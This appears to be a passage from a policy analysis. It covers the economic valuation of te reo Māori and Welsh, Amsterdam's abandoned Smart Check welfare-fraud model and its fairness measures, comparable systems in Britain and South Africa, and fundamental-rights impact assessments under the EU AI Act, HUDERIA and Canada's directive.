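New Zealand has spent far more per speaker than Wales. Papa Reo costs about NZ$8.70 (roughly £4) a year for each speaker of te reo. A Welsh minister said in 2024 that the government had invested £2.5 million in Welsh language technology since 2018, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*. That is 50p to 80p a year per speaker, depending on whether the number of speakers comes from survey or census figures. The comparison somewhat overstates New Zealand's spending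 on te reo, because Papa Reo also covers other languages.

### Four kinds of value

Long before this, the language policy economists François Grin and François Vaillancourt examined what a language is worth in *Language Revitalisation Policy* (1998), which they wrote for the New Zealand Treasury. They separated a language's value to one person from its value to society, and its market value from its non-market value. The examples in the table are illustrations.

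| | Market value | Non-market value |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A broadcaster pays a presenter more because she speaks te reo | A man understands a recording of his late grandmother |
| Social | Publishers, schools and tourism firms across the country earn income from te reo | Each new speaker gives all the others one more person to talk to |

Economists can estimate the market value of a language from wages and sales, much as De Simone and colleagues converted test scores into pay. For a small language this value is usually modest, and a policy based on it alone would encourage young Māori people to study Mandarin instead of te reo. Most of the case for te reo rests on its non-market value. The social value of a language is also greater than the sum of its private values, because each new speaker makes it more useful to the others.

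Grin and Vaillancourt later compared language policies in Wales, Ireland and the Basque Country by cost-effectiveness, which avoids putting a price on the language. An official could assess the transcription tool Trawsgrifiwr the same way, dividing its cost by the extra hours of Welsh that people speak or read because of it. That would help her choose between the tool and a Welsh-language nursery, but it wouldn't show whether either is worth the money.

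### Asking people what a language is worth

Economists can estimate the value of non-market benefits using contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for a specific change. In a well-designed survey, researchers describe the change exactly (say, five years of funding for Welsh speech tools) and name a realistic way of paying, such as a rise in council tax. They give each household one randomly chosen amount and ask whether it would vote for the change at that cost. They then use the share of yes votes at each amount to estimate average willingness to pay.

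Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Welsh households would pay £5 a year, 40% would pay £10, 15% would pay £20 and 5% would pay £40. A cautious analyst counts only the highest of these amounts that each household would pay. The 20% who would pay £5 but not £10 count as £5, the next 25% as £10, the next 10% as £20 and the last 5% as £40, which gives an average of £7.50 per household. Across 1.35 million households, that is about £10 million a year, about 24 times what Wales has been spending.

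The UK's culture department uses surveys like this in its Culture and Heritage Capital programme, launched in 2021. The programme treats museums, historic buildings and collections as capital that yields benefits year after year, so that officials can include those benefits in a Green Book appraisal. A study by Hasan Bakhshi and colleagues (2015) found that visitors to the Natural History Museum in London, which is free, would pay about £7 a visit. Because surveying every site would be expensive, the programme also encourages benefit transfer, in which officials apply values from places already surveyed to similar ones. This works better for museums than for Welsh, because there are many museums to compare.

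### What goes wrong with the answers

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies that compared hypothetical answers with real payments. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, and a few extreme results raised the average to 2.6. Dividing the invented £7.50 by 2.6 leaves £2.88 per household, well above the roughly 30p that the Welsh tools cost, so overstatement alone wouldn't change the decision.

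Insensitivity to scope is a more serious problem. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have been expressing a general concern for birds rather than valuing the number saved. Similarly, a household asked about Trawsgrifiwr might offer the £7.50 it feels it should contribute to Welsh, then offer the same again when asked about voices for blind pupils. Adding up the answers for twenty such projects would give a total far above what the household would pay for all of them together. Richard Carson, who defends the method, replied in 1997 that most studies testing for the problem had found higher values for larger amounts, and he blamed poor surveys for the rest. His reply is somewhat reassuring,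 but values can rise with the amount and still rise much too little.

People also demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) reviewed 76 studies and found that they typically demanded about 3.3 times as much, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large when a good has no close substitute, and English is a poor substitute for te reo for someone whose grandparents spoke it.

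Whether to ask people what they would pay to keep a language or what they would accept for losing it depends on who already has a right to the language. Asking New Zealanders what they would pay to keep te reo assumes that they may let it go if the price is too high. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, found that te reo was a treasure the Crown had a duty to protect. On that view, the right question is what Māori would accept for losing it. Survey practitioners usually ask what people would pay anyway. An expert panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended this to the US government in 1993 because it gives lower, more conservative figures.

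### Whether a language should have a price

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argued that people value things in different ways, such as using, respecting or loving them. A price suits things that people use and are happy to exchange, but putting even a high price on a friendship or a sacred place misunderstands what is good about it. She also objected that surveys treat people as consumers when many of them hold a view as citizens about what their country owes. Someone who tells an interviewer that te reo isn't for sale has given a considered answer, but analysts commonly classify it as a protest and leave it out of the average.

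Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, put more weight on what happens in government offices. In *Priceless* (2004) they argued that once officials price some effects, they tend to overlook those without a price, and that the prices hide political choices behind technical language. With Rachel Massey, they also applied cost-benefit methods to past American decisions, including the removal of lead from petrol and the refusal to dam the Grand Canyon, and concluded that both would probably have failed a cost-benefit test at the time.

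Defenders of pricing also start from the observation that effects without a price disappear from view. They argue that a finance ministry with a fixed budget, seeing a cost of £400,000 and no figure for the benefit, will treat the benefit as zero, so a rough number protects Welsh better than a principle does. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman disagreed, arguing in 1994 that a contingent valuation figure is no better than no number, because survey answers that barely change with the amount of the good on offer carry almost no information about its value.

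New Zealand's experience suggests that a benefit without a monetary estimate need not count as zero when a legal or political commitment supports it. The 2026 Budget set aside NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting. In the New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026), Tama Potaka, the minister who announced the funding, justified it by the way te reo connects people to their past, their land and each other. It is still possible to work out how much people would have to value a grant's benefits for the spending to be worthwhile. Papa Reo costs each New Zealander about 37 cents a year, so it is worthwhile if the average resident values its tools at that much or more. Testing this switching value requires much less survey evidence than a full valuation would, and sceptics can dispute it.

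Pricing looks least justified for deciding whether te reo should survive. Surveys are least reliable on that question, and the people with most at stake are about 17% of the population being polled. Comparing costs is more useful for choosing between ways of supporting the language. Neither method settles how much to spend in total, which ministers have to defend as a political judgement.

### How Māori data advocates put it

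Māori writers on data mostly focus on who has authority over it. Tahu Kukutai, a demographer at the University of Waikato, explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024) that the treaty upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and that Māori increasingly regard data as *taonga*. She argues that privacy law protects individuals, whereas Māori claim rights as a group. A recording of an elder may reveal things about a whole family or tribe, so the elder's consent alone may not be enough.

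Te Hiku has turned this into terms of use. Anyone who wants to connect software to Papa Reo has to sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking people, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text and speech. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions of RNZ's archive deal, including a ban on making money from access to the recordings and a review of how well the tools handle dialect.

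A conventional appraisal would probably count these restrictions as a cost, because fewer people can build on the data. Te Hiku argues that most Māori lack the money and skills to profit from open data, so opening it would mainly benefit companies elsewhere. An appraiser could account for that with distributional weights. But the licence also describes simply giving the data away as a way of letting Māori be "colonised digitally". Its writers would hold that view even if every Māori household ended up with better software, so this objection doesn't fit in a table of benefits.

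The complaint has become more common as AI companies look for new data. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported Māori experts' warnings that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In August the Māori technology advocate Dayle Takitimu based the case on human rights and the treaty (Tukaki, 2026, *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu*).

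Te Hiku's agreement binds only those who sign it, so it does not bind a company that trains a model on te reo from public websites without signing. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

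## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam checks every welfare application, so applicants cannot refuse scrutiny. A caseworker reads the form and, if something looks wrong, passes it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's role. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The fullest account is a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It quotes a city projection that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save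 €2.4 million a year. The two are linked because people have to repay any excess benefit they receive. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

### What the city was trying to avoid

Dutch officials had a poor record with fraud scores. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet, the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), that more than a hundred municipalities used for two decades. Amsterdam was one of them. The scorecard's risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. After using an algorithm to build risk profiles, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or migrants' children. Some families fell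 into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. In 2023 journalists found that a model Rotterdam had used was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city had never tested it for these biases.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that officials could inspect. It gives each feature, such as the applicant's assets, a separate score and adds the scores together, so an official can see how much each feature raised or lowered the total. The model flagged an application for investigation if the total, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.56.

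The model used 15 features, including income, assets, housing situation, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcode, which can indicate someone's ethnic group.

The training data were weaker. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using labels based on the investigators' conclusions, and admitted that these labels were partly subjective. The data also covered only people whom staff had already found suspicious. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

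### The objection from claimants

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. The council still objected after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It added that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

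The 3% fraud rate seems to be a stronger argument than the city allowed. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent and 970 would not. Caseworkers' flags were right somewhat less than half the time. To be right half the time, a model could wrongly flag only 30 of the 970, or about 3%, even if it caught every fraud. The target would be a little easier if flagging honest mistakes on the forms also counted as being right.

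Letting people appeal does not seem to meet this kind of objection. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which summarises research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. The researchers want claimants involved in designing such systems. Amsterdam did involve claimants, but only until they opposed its model.

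### Measuring fairness for two groups

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out four ways to compare the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last row below can be derived from the other four.

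| Measure | What it is | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
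| Share caught | Right flags, as a share of people with something wrong | 44% | 59% |

A model is fair by one of these measures if both groups have the same figure. By the false discovery rate, this model was slightly unfair to Dutch people, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. It was unfair to the other group by both the false positive share and the false positive rate.

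The city chose the false positive share as its measure. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear the same burden of them, whereas the false discovery rate is mainly about efficiency. By the chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, people with non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as Westerners, and men 14% more likely than women. However, this measure understates the risk to honest applicants. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group with nothing wrong in their applications, which was 53% for the Dutch and 40% for the non-Dutch. Among people with nothing wrong, the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged.

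The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few governments do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B have something wrong with their applications. The model flags 100 people in group B and is right about 60 of them. The table shows three ways it could treat group A (the numbers are invented).

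| Group | Flags | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of flags | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| A, same wrong flags and same accuracy | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 30% |
| A, same accuracy and same share caught | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| A, same wrong flags and same share caught | 160 | 120 | 40 | 75% | 60% |

Each version of group A matches group B on two measures and differs on the third. The reason is a simple identity. If p is the share of a group with something wrong, c the share of those whom the model catches, and v the accuracy of its flags, then the share of the group wrongly flagged is

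W = p × c × (1 − v) / v

If p differs between two groups, then c, v and W cannot all be equal, unless the flags are never wrong (v = 1) or the model catches nobody. The groups can have equal shares of wrong flags and equally accurate flags only if the model misses a larger share of the problems in one group. In the second row, it misses 140 of the 200 in group A but only 40 of the 100 in group B. If a city requires the model to catch the same share in every group, it has to accept a difference in either the share of wrong flags or the accuracy of the flags.

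A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But with a model of roughly fixed quality, like Amsterdam's, someone has to choose which definition to prioritize.

### Reweighting, reviews and the pilot

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases labelled worthy of investigation counted less if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one, and the reverse applied to cases with nothing wrong. In the standard version of this technique, analysts choose weights that give both groups the same share of worthy cases. If 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases were worthy, each worthy non-Western case would get a weight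 of 0.875 and each worthy Western case 1.17, making the share 52.5% in both groups. A feature that only gives information about nationality then no longer helps the model predict which cases are worthy.

It worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected from the identity. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, also grew.

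The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, and the city assessed its impact on privacy and human rights. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected. He wrote to officials that correcting the model for migrants in general could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting it for migrant women could still leave out those in certain postcodes.

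Amsterdam piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the pilot's dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August. When the model flagged an application, one member of the enforcement staff checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision.

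The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were correct. Its bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is what one would expect of a model trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious. Raising the threshold would have fixed that, but not necessarily the bias. The evidence for the bias may be weaker than it sounds, however. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if the rate of wrong flags were higher. The comparison with caseworkers is also unclear, because a human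 reviewed the same applications according to the journalists' main article, while the model replaced human screening altogether according to the technical account.

De Koning's team wanted to test for about 12 more months, which the small sample would have justified. But the tests would have involved people who needed the money, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

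The city estimated it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, or about €330 for each application in the pilot. The estimate is rough because existing staff did most of the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, pointed to the opportunity cost and recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

By then the city had also abolished the Participation Council, in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new advisory council followed a year later. Its founding ordinance, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), bars former members from joining, with the stated aim of giving other people a turn. Nothing in these documents links the change to Smart Check, but it did remove the people who had objected. Open Research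 Amsterdam, a city platform, now lists the project as an example of citizen participation to which the Participation Council gave "valuable input", without mentioning that the council wanted the project stopped.

### What a wrongful investigation costs

Amsterdam's projection included the money saved and the number of people kept out of debt. It left out the burden on applicants who have done nothing wrong, such as one who spends three weeks looking for old bank statements while her first payment is late. Business cases normally omit this kind of burden because it falls outside the city's budget. Nobody seems to have estimated it, so the figures below are assumptions.

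A wrongful investigation might cost an applicant €1,500, mostly in stress. HM Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance valued one point of life satisfaction on the ten-point scale at £13,000 per person per year, so a month spent one point lower costs about €1,250. Ten hours of the applicant's time add €100, and borrowing to cover the late payment adds €150.

Suppose the city also gets 6,000 applications a year, roughly the pace of the pilot, and caseworkers flag 7% of them and are right half the time. They would then open 420 investigations, 210 of them wrongful. Each correct flag saves €19,200 (the projected €2.4 million divided by 125 people), and each investigation costs €1,000 in staff time.

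The table compares two models with these caseworkers. The first raises 400 flags and is right 60% of the time, in line with the 20% improvement in the internal tests. The second raises 600 flags and is right half the time, matching the pattern in the pilot.

| Change per year compared with caseworkers (illustration) | Model as hoped | Model as in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 20 fewer | 180 more |
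| Correct flags | 30 more | 90 more |
| Wrongful investigations | 50 fewer | 90 more |
| Gain in the usual business case | €596,000 | €1,548,000 |
| Gain after counting €1,500 per wrongful investigation | €671,000 | €1,413,000 |
| The same, without the benefits saved | €95,000 | −€315,000 |

The worse model comes out well ahead in the usual business case, because more investigations find more errors and the city does not pay for the ones that find nothing. Including a cost of €1,500 to the applicant for each wrongful investigation narrows the gap, but not enough to change the result. The two models would be equal if that cost were €6,800, equivalent to more than five months at one point lower on the scale. That is probably too high for an average case, but not for someone who loses her home over a late payment.

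The last row matters more. Like Togo's cash payments, the benefits saved are a transfer between taxpayers and applicants, so they cancel out in an appraisal that covers everyone. With distributional weights, they would count as a net loss. Many people would object that money someone has no right to should not count as her loss. That seems right for deliberate fraud, but less obviously so for a mistake on a form. An appraiser who leaves out the transfers finds that the pilot model did harm, and that the model would have done a little good if it had worked as hoped. About four-fifths of that good would have come from sparing 50 people an investigation, a benefit the city wanted but assigned no value to.

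### Britain and South Africa

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a similar model since 2021. It scores requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then agreed.

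Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request flagged, and the flags were about equally accurate for both groups. The department regards the equal accuracy as reassuring. The same figures would count as serious bias by Amsterdam's measure, because non-UK nationals were also about 2.27 times as likely to have a request wrongly flagged. This happened even though the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026).

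For people aged 55 to 65 the model failed on both counts. It flagged them 2.8 times as often as 35- to 44-year-olds and was right only 0.58 times as often. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it, on the grounds that a human makes every decision and that a genuine claimant whom the model flags typically waits one extra day. It could not test for differences by sex, race or disability, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Its method was better than Amsterdam's in one way, because it also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, without telling them which are which. This shows how much fraud the model misses.

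Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests for advances. That is a small saving of at most £714 per rejection, and the model's running cost was undisclosed. If one flag in three was right, two genuine claimants were flagged for each rejection, and a cost of £357 to each would cancel the saving. A day's delay normally costs a claimant far less than that, but people who ask for an advance often lack money for food.

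The department is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and the department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it uses no such model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not formally a fraud investigation, but a claimant may not notice the difference.

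In 2020, South Africa's government introduced automated vetting to decide who could receive its Social Relief of Distress grant. A think tank and a campaign group sued, and the High Court found the system unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. A mistake in that system can mean no grant at all, which is far worse for the applicant than a day's delay. Togo's programme also made this kind of exclusion error.

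### Two readings of the result

One view is that Amsterdam did what a careful government should. It assessed its caseworkers before replacing them, published the model's features, let journalists run their own tests on real data and stopped when the results were bad. The damage was limited to about €535,000 and any harm to applicants wrongly flagged in the pilot. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and that it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

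De Zwart and the Participation Council conclude the opposite, that others should not try, because Amsterdam had good intentions, outside advice and several years and still could not produce a model it was willing to defend. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always said so. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

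The pilot supports the first view more than the second. Its threshold was set too low and its sample was 1,600, so it does not show that such a model could never work, and the bias may partly be noise because it changed direction between tests. But the council's main argument did not depend on the pilot. When 3% of applications are fraudulent, most of the people a screening tool could harm are honest, and better data would not change that. The tool's flags would have to be much more accurate than the caseworkers' to justify using it, and in the pilot they were no more accurate.

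De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Amsterdam has since introduced something a little like it, though people still have to apply. Since July 2025, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Discharge advice tool*, an algorithm has identified which applications for city tax relief qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. A mistake by this algorithm is less likely to lead to an investigation than a mistake by the fraud model.

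## Rights impact assessments and public registers of AI

Amsterdam chose to assess Smart Check's effects on human rights. Public bodies across the European Union will soon have to do something similar for many of their systems under the EU AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 27 of the Act requires the organisation that uses such a system, not the company that sells it, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. These are the rights in the EU's charter, such as privacy, equality and the rights of the child.

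### Who must assess, and from when

Article 27 requires rights impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI by public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that score people's credit, and insurers that price life and health cover. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, marking exams and prioritising emergency calls. Systems that keep water, energy and traffic running are also high-risk, but the article exempts them.

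Much public-sector AI falls outside the duty. Article 27 does not cover AI in medical devices, which the Act regulates separately, so a Swedish hospital that uses AI to help read mammograms does not have to carry out an assessment. A ministry that gives its staff Copilot, or a council that uses software to route minibuses, does not normally have to either.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect and postponed it to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly. A city that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for two years and nine months without an assessment.

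The organisation must send the results of the completed assessment to its national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI products, but it does not need the authority's permission to go ahead. It submits them on a template that the EU's AI Office has to write. The European Commission still listed the template as in preparation in 2025, although *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed the template's main elements.

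The 2026 law also lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the decision to keep the rights assessment but warned that this shortcut could narrow it to data protection. The worry is reasonable, because a system can handle personal data lawfully and still wrongly put some families at the back of a queue.

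### A filled-in example for social housing

In this invented example, a city has 12,000 households waiting for social housing and about 800 homes to let each year. Staff rank applicants with a points system, which the city wants to replace with software that predicts how badly each household needs a home. The table gives the six pieces of information that Article 27 requires.

| Required content | The city's answer (invented) |
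|---|---|
| How the organisation will use the system | The software ranks all eligible households. When a home falls vacant, a housing officer offers it to the highest-ranked household that it suits. The software does not decide who is eligible. |
| Period and frequency of use | Three years from January 2028. The ranking updates every night and guides about 800 lettings a year. |
| People and groups it is likely to affect | All 12,000 households, especially homeless people, wheelchair users, refugees, people who have fled a violent partner, and children in overcrowded homes. |
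| Specific risks of harm to them | The software ranks people too low if their address history has gaps, which is true of 9% of applicants. In a test on last year's files, 15 households in severe need would have lost the home they got under the points system. Most were refugees or women who had fled violence. Each would have spent about another year in a hostel or on someone's floor. |
| Human oversight | Officers see the main reasons for each rank and can change it. They have ten minutes per case, and a manager reviews the number of changes each month. |
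| What happens if the harm occurs, including complaints | The head of housing can suspend the software and return to the points system within a day. Applicants can ask for a review, with an answer in ten working days. A household that missed out through an error gets the next suitable home. |

The fourth answer is the hardest to write well, because the city has to test the software on real files before it can give a number. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), lists signs of a weak assessment, such as concluding "minimal risk" without evidence or offering only staff training as a safeguard. A city could write "some applicants may receive an inaccurate rank" without learning anything about the software.

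None of the six headings covers whether the city considered alternatives or whether it should go ahead. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights designed a fuller process that includes both, as well as consultation with the people affected. The AI Act's preamble encourages consultation, but the Act does not require it. Organisations that do consult may do so only briefly. The Dutch government's assessment tool, published in English (Government of the Netherlands, 2022), involves lawyers and project leaders in all four stages but citizen panels and interest groups in only one.

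### HUDERIA and Canada's score

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment). HUDERIA is voluntary guidance that supports the organisation's treaty on AI.

Assessors first identify the risk factors in a system's purpose, design and setting, which determine how extensive the rest of the assessment needs to be. They then consult people whom the system may affect. They judge each possible harm by how grave it is, how many people it would affect, whether it could be undone, and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to avoid the harm or, failing that, to reduce it, repair it or compensate people for it. In the housing example, the harm affects few people but is grave and only partly reversible, because a family can get a home a year later but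 the children will still have spent that year in a hostel.

HUDERIA leaves assessors to decide what follows from their findings, whereas Canada's federal government uses a score. Since 2019 its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate decisions about people or businesses. Answers about the system, its data and the consequences of the decision add risk points. Answers about safeguards, such as bias tests and consultation, add mitigation points. If a department gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

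| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The system | At least one expert source | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person | At least one expert source | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | At least two expert sources | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

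Higher levels also have stricter requirements for staff training and explanations to applicants, and departments must publish the results. This approach has a big advantage over Article 27 because departments know in advance what each level requires, and outsiders can check whether they have complied.

The thresholds can let a department avoid one of the most important safeguards by adopting others, though. Suppose the housing software scored 58%. At level III, a person would have to make the final decision. If the city then earned enough mitigation points, the score would drop below 50%, and level II would let the software decide alone. Departments also answer the questions about themselves, so a department that would rather not employ a reviewer has a reason to choose answers that lower its score.

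A single score can also hide who bears the risk. A system that mildly inconveniences everyone may score about the same as one that leaves 15 families homeless. HUDERIA handles this better because assessors consider each harm separately, but two teams could assess the same system with it and reach opposite conclusions.

### Rights as limits and rights in the balance

In the test, the housing software displaced 15 households in severe need. It also found 75 households in severe need that the points system had missed, which the table does not show. Whether the city may use the software depends partly on how a right is defined.

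On one view, a right limits what a government may do, whatever the benefits. Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), meaning that they rule out certain actions rather than merely count against them. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that rights trump ordinary arguments about the general welfare. European law treats the ban on torture this way, and no benefit can justify breaking it.

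If people have a right of this kind not to lose their place in a queue because of their origin, the city must not use software that ranks refugees lower for being refugees, whether it helps 75 households or 7,500.

The city still has to allocate the homes somehow. The points system also leaves 75 households in severe need without a home, and they may reasonably ask why their exclusion is bad luck while the exclusion of the other 15 would be a violation. A defender of strict limits can reply that the reason for the exclusion matters, because staff missed the 75 through scattered mistakes, whereas the software would rank people lower for something closely tied to being a refugee. That reply fails if the mistakes in the points system also fall mostly on one group, so the city would need to test its staff as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers.

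Under the EU charter, a government may limit most rights if a law provides for the limit, the essence of the right survives, and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. To judge necessity and proportionality, courts usually ask in turn whether the measure helps to achieve the aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the remaining harm.

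Lawmakers apply the same reasoning to their own rules. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. The European Union defended it as narrow because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and requires only reasonable safeguards from companies whose products have other purposes.

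For the housing software, the step about milder measures is decisive. The 15 households lose out mostly because of gaps in their address history. About 1,080 applicants have such gaps, and an officer could read each file in half an hour. That would take 540 hours a year and cost about €21,600 at €40 an hour, or €1,440 for each household spared. If this review works, the city does not need to rank these applicants by software alone and so is not allowed to, even though the software helps five times as many households as it harms.

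A good appraisal would probably reach the same result, since officials should have put "software plus manual reading" on their shortlist. But an appraiser would treat the cheaper version without manual reading as a worse option that a tight budget could still justify. Under the rights test, the city would need a much stronger reason for choosing it than saving €21,600.

If nothing milder works, the city has to weigh the 75 against the 15. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, argue that a harm counts for more than a benefit of the same size. They say harming someone can be justified if the person deserves it, if the person has consented to it, or if it prevents a greater harm. Only the last could apply here. If missing out on a home is equally bad for every household, using the software is justified unless a harm counts for more than five times as much as an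 equal benefit. They also hold that avoidable harms weigh more, which again favours reading the files by hand.

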